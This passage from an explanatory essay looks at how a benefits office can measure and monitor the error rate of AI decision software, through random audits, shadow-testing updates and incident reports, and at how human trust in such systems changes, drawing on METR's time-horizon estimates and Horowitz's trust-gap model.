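A short lapse can do a lot of damage once people have stopped expecting errors. Suppose an update raises *e* from 0.5% to 10%. The office handles about 8,300 claims a month, so with *a* at 90%, about 750 wrong decisions pass in the first month, more than in a normal year. If nobody notices for two months, the year's total reaches about 1,875, which is higher than before the repairs.

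The office can notice sooner by auditing 100 random claims every month, which takes about 17 hours, and investigating if it finds four or more errors. At the normal error rate, this would cause a false alarm about once in 50 years. If *e* jumped to 10%, the first full month's audit would catch it 99% of the time. But if *e* rose back to 2%, a given month's audit would catch it only about one time in seven. The office could raise that chance to about four in five by auditing 400 claims a month and investigating if it finds six or more errors, but it would then have a false alarm about every five years.

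Monitoring detects a bad update only after claimants have received wrong decisions. To re-validate the software before an update goes live, the office can run the old and new versions on last year's claims and check the claims on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 100,000. Every recommendation is either to grant or to refuse, so exactly one version is right on each of these. If the new version is right on 250 and the old one on 150, the update removes 100 errors overall, and *e* falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The auditors need to check only the 400 claims, which takes about 67 hours. The old evidence then applies to the new version, but only for the kinds of claim the office received last year.

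Incident reports can reveal failures too rare for either method. If the software confuses one claimant in 100,000 with a dead person, a monthly audit of 400 claims will almost never find the case, but the claimant will notice when her payments stop. Reports can't measure *e*, because people report only what they notice and think worth the trouble. Reporting also depends on how the institution treats people who complain. Postmasters reported Horizon's errors for years, and the Post Office treated many of them as thieves.

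### More capable is not the same as more reliable

A newer system may do harder work without doing ordinary work reliably enough. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

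METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. With these two figures, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 2 to 1 at half an hour and even odds at an hour. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 98% success, the benefits software's level before the repairs, only on tasks that take a person just over a minute. The tests can't support extrapolating that far, and most of METR's tasks involve software rather than benefit claims. But the estimate shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether a model is dependable enough for a particular job.

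Later models can handle much longer tasks, but their 50% and 80% horizons don't always rise together. In METR's first estimates for two models released in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, compared with under three for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes compared with 32. The margins of error were wide, so the difference at 80% may be due to chance. An office that upgraded to Opus 4.5 because of its longer 50% horizon would still have had no evidence that it was more reliable.

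### Trust over a technology's life

Users' beliefs also change as a technology matures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), an article about AI and nuclear weapons, describes three periods. In the first, which Horowitz calls the automation bias period, enthusiasm makes people think a technology works better than it does. Accidents and disappointments then lower trust while the technology keeps improving, which produces a "trust gap". He gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. With experience, expectations eventually match performance.

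If this is right, over-trust is most dangerous early on, and knowledge is the main remedy. Horowitz says his research with Lauren Kahn found overconfidence in AI among people with a little knowledge of it. But he calls the three-period model "notional" and accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. One of his examples of automation bias is also doubtful. He writes that the Air France pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgment, but the autopilot had disconnected more than four minutes before the crash.

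Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new, while Bainbridge expects people to monitor a system less well after it has worked well for a long time. Both can be right, because Horowitz is describing people's beliefs about a system and Bainbridge their ability to notice problems and act on them. If improved software is right on 99.5% of claims, a caseworker who believes exactly that is perfectly calibrated but may still miss nine in ten of its errors. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful where a mistake would be catastrophic, as in detecting a missile attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a malfunction.

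Current AI systems may also be replaced before their users reach the calibrated period. Suppose the benefits office's vendor replaces the model every six months. At an *e* of 0.5% and an *a* of 90%, all the caseworkers together would catch about 25 errors before the next version arrived, too few for them to learn where the model goes wrong.
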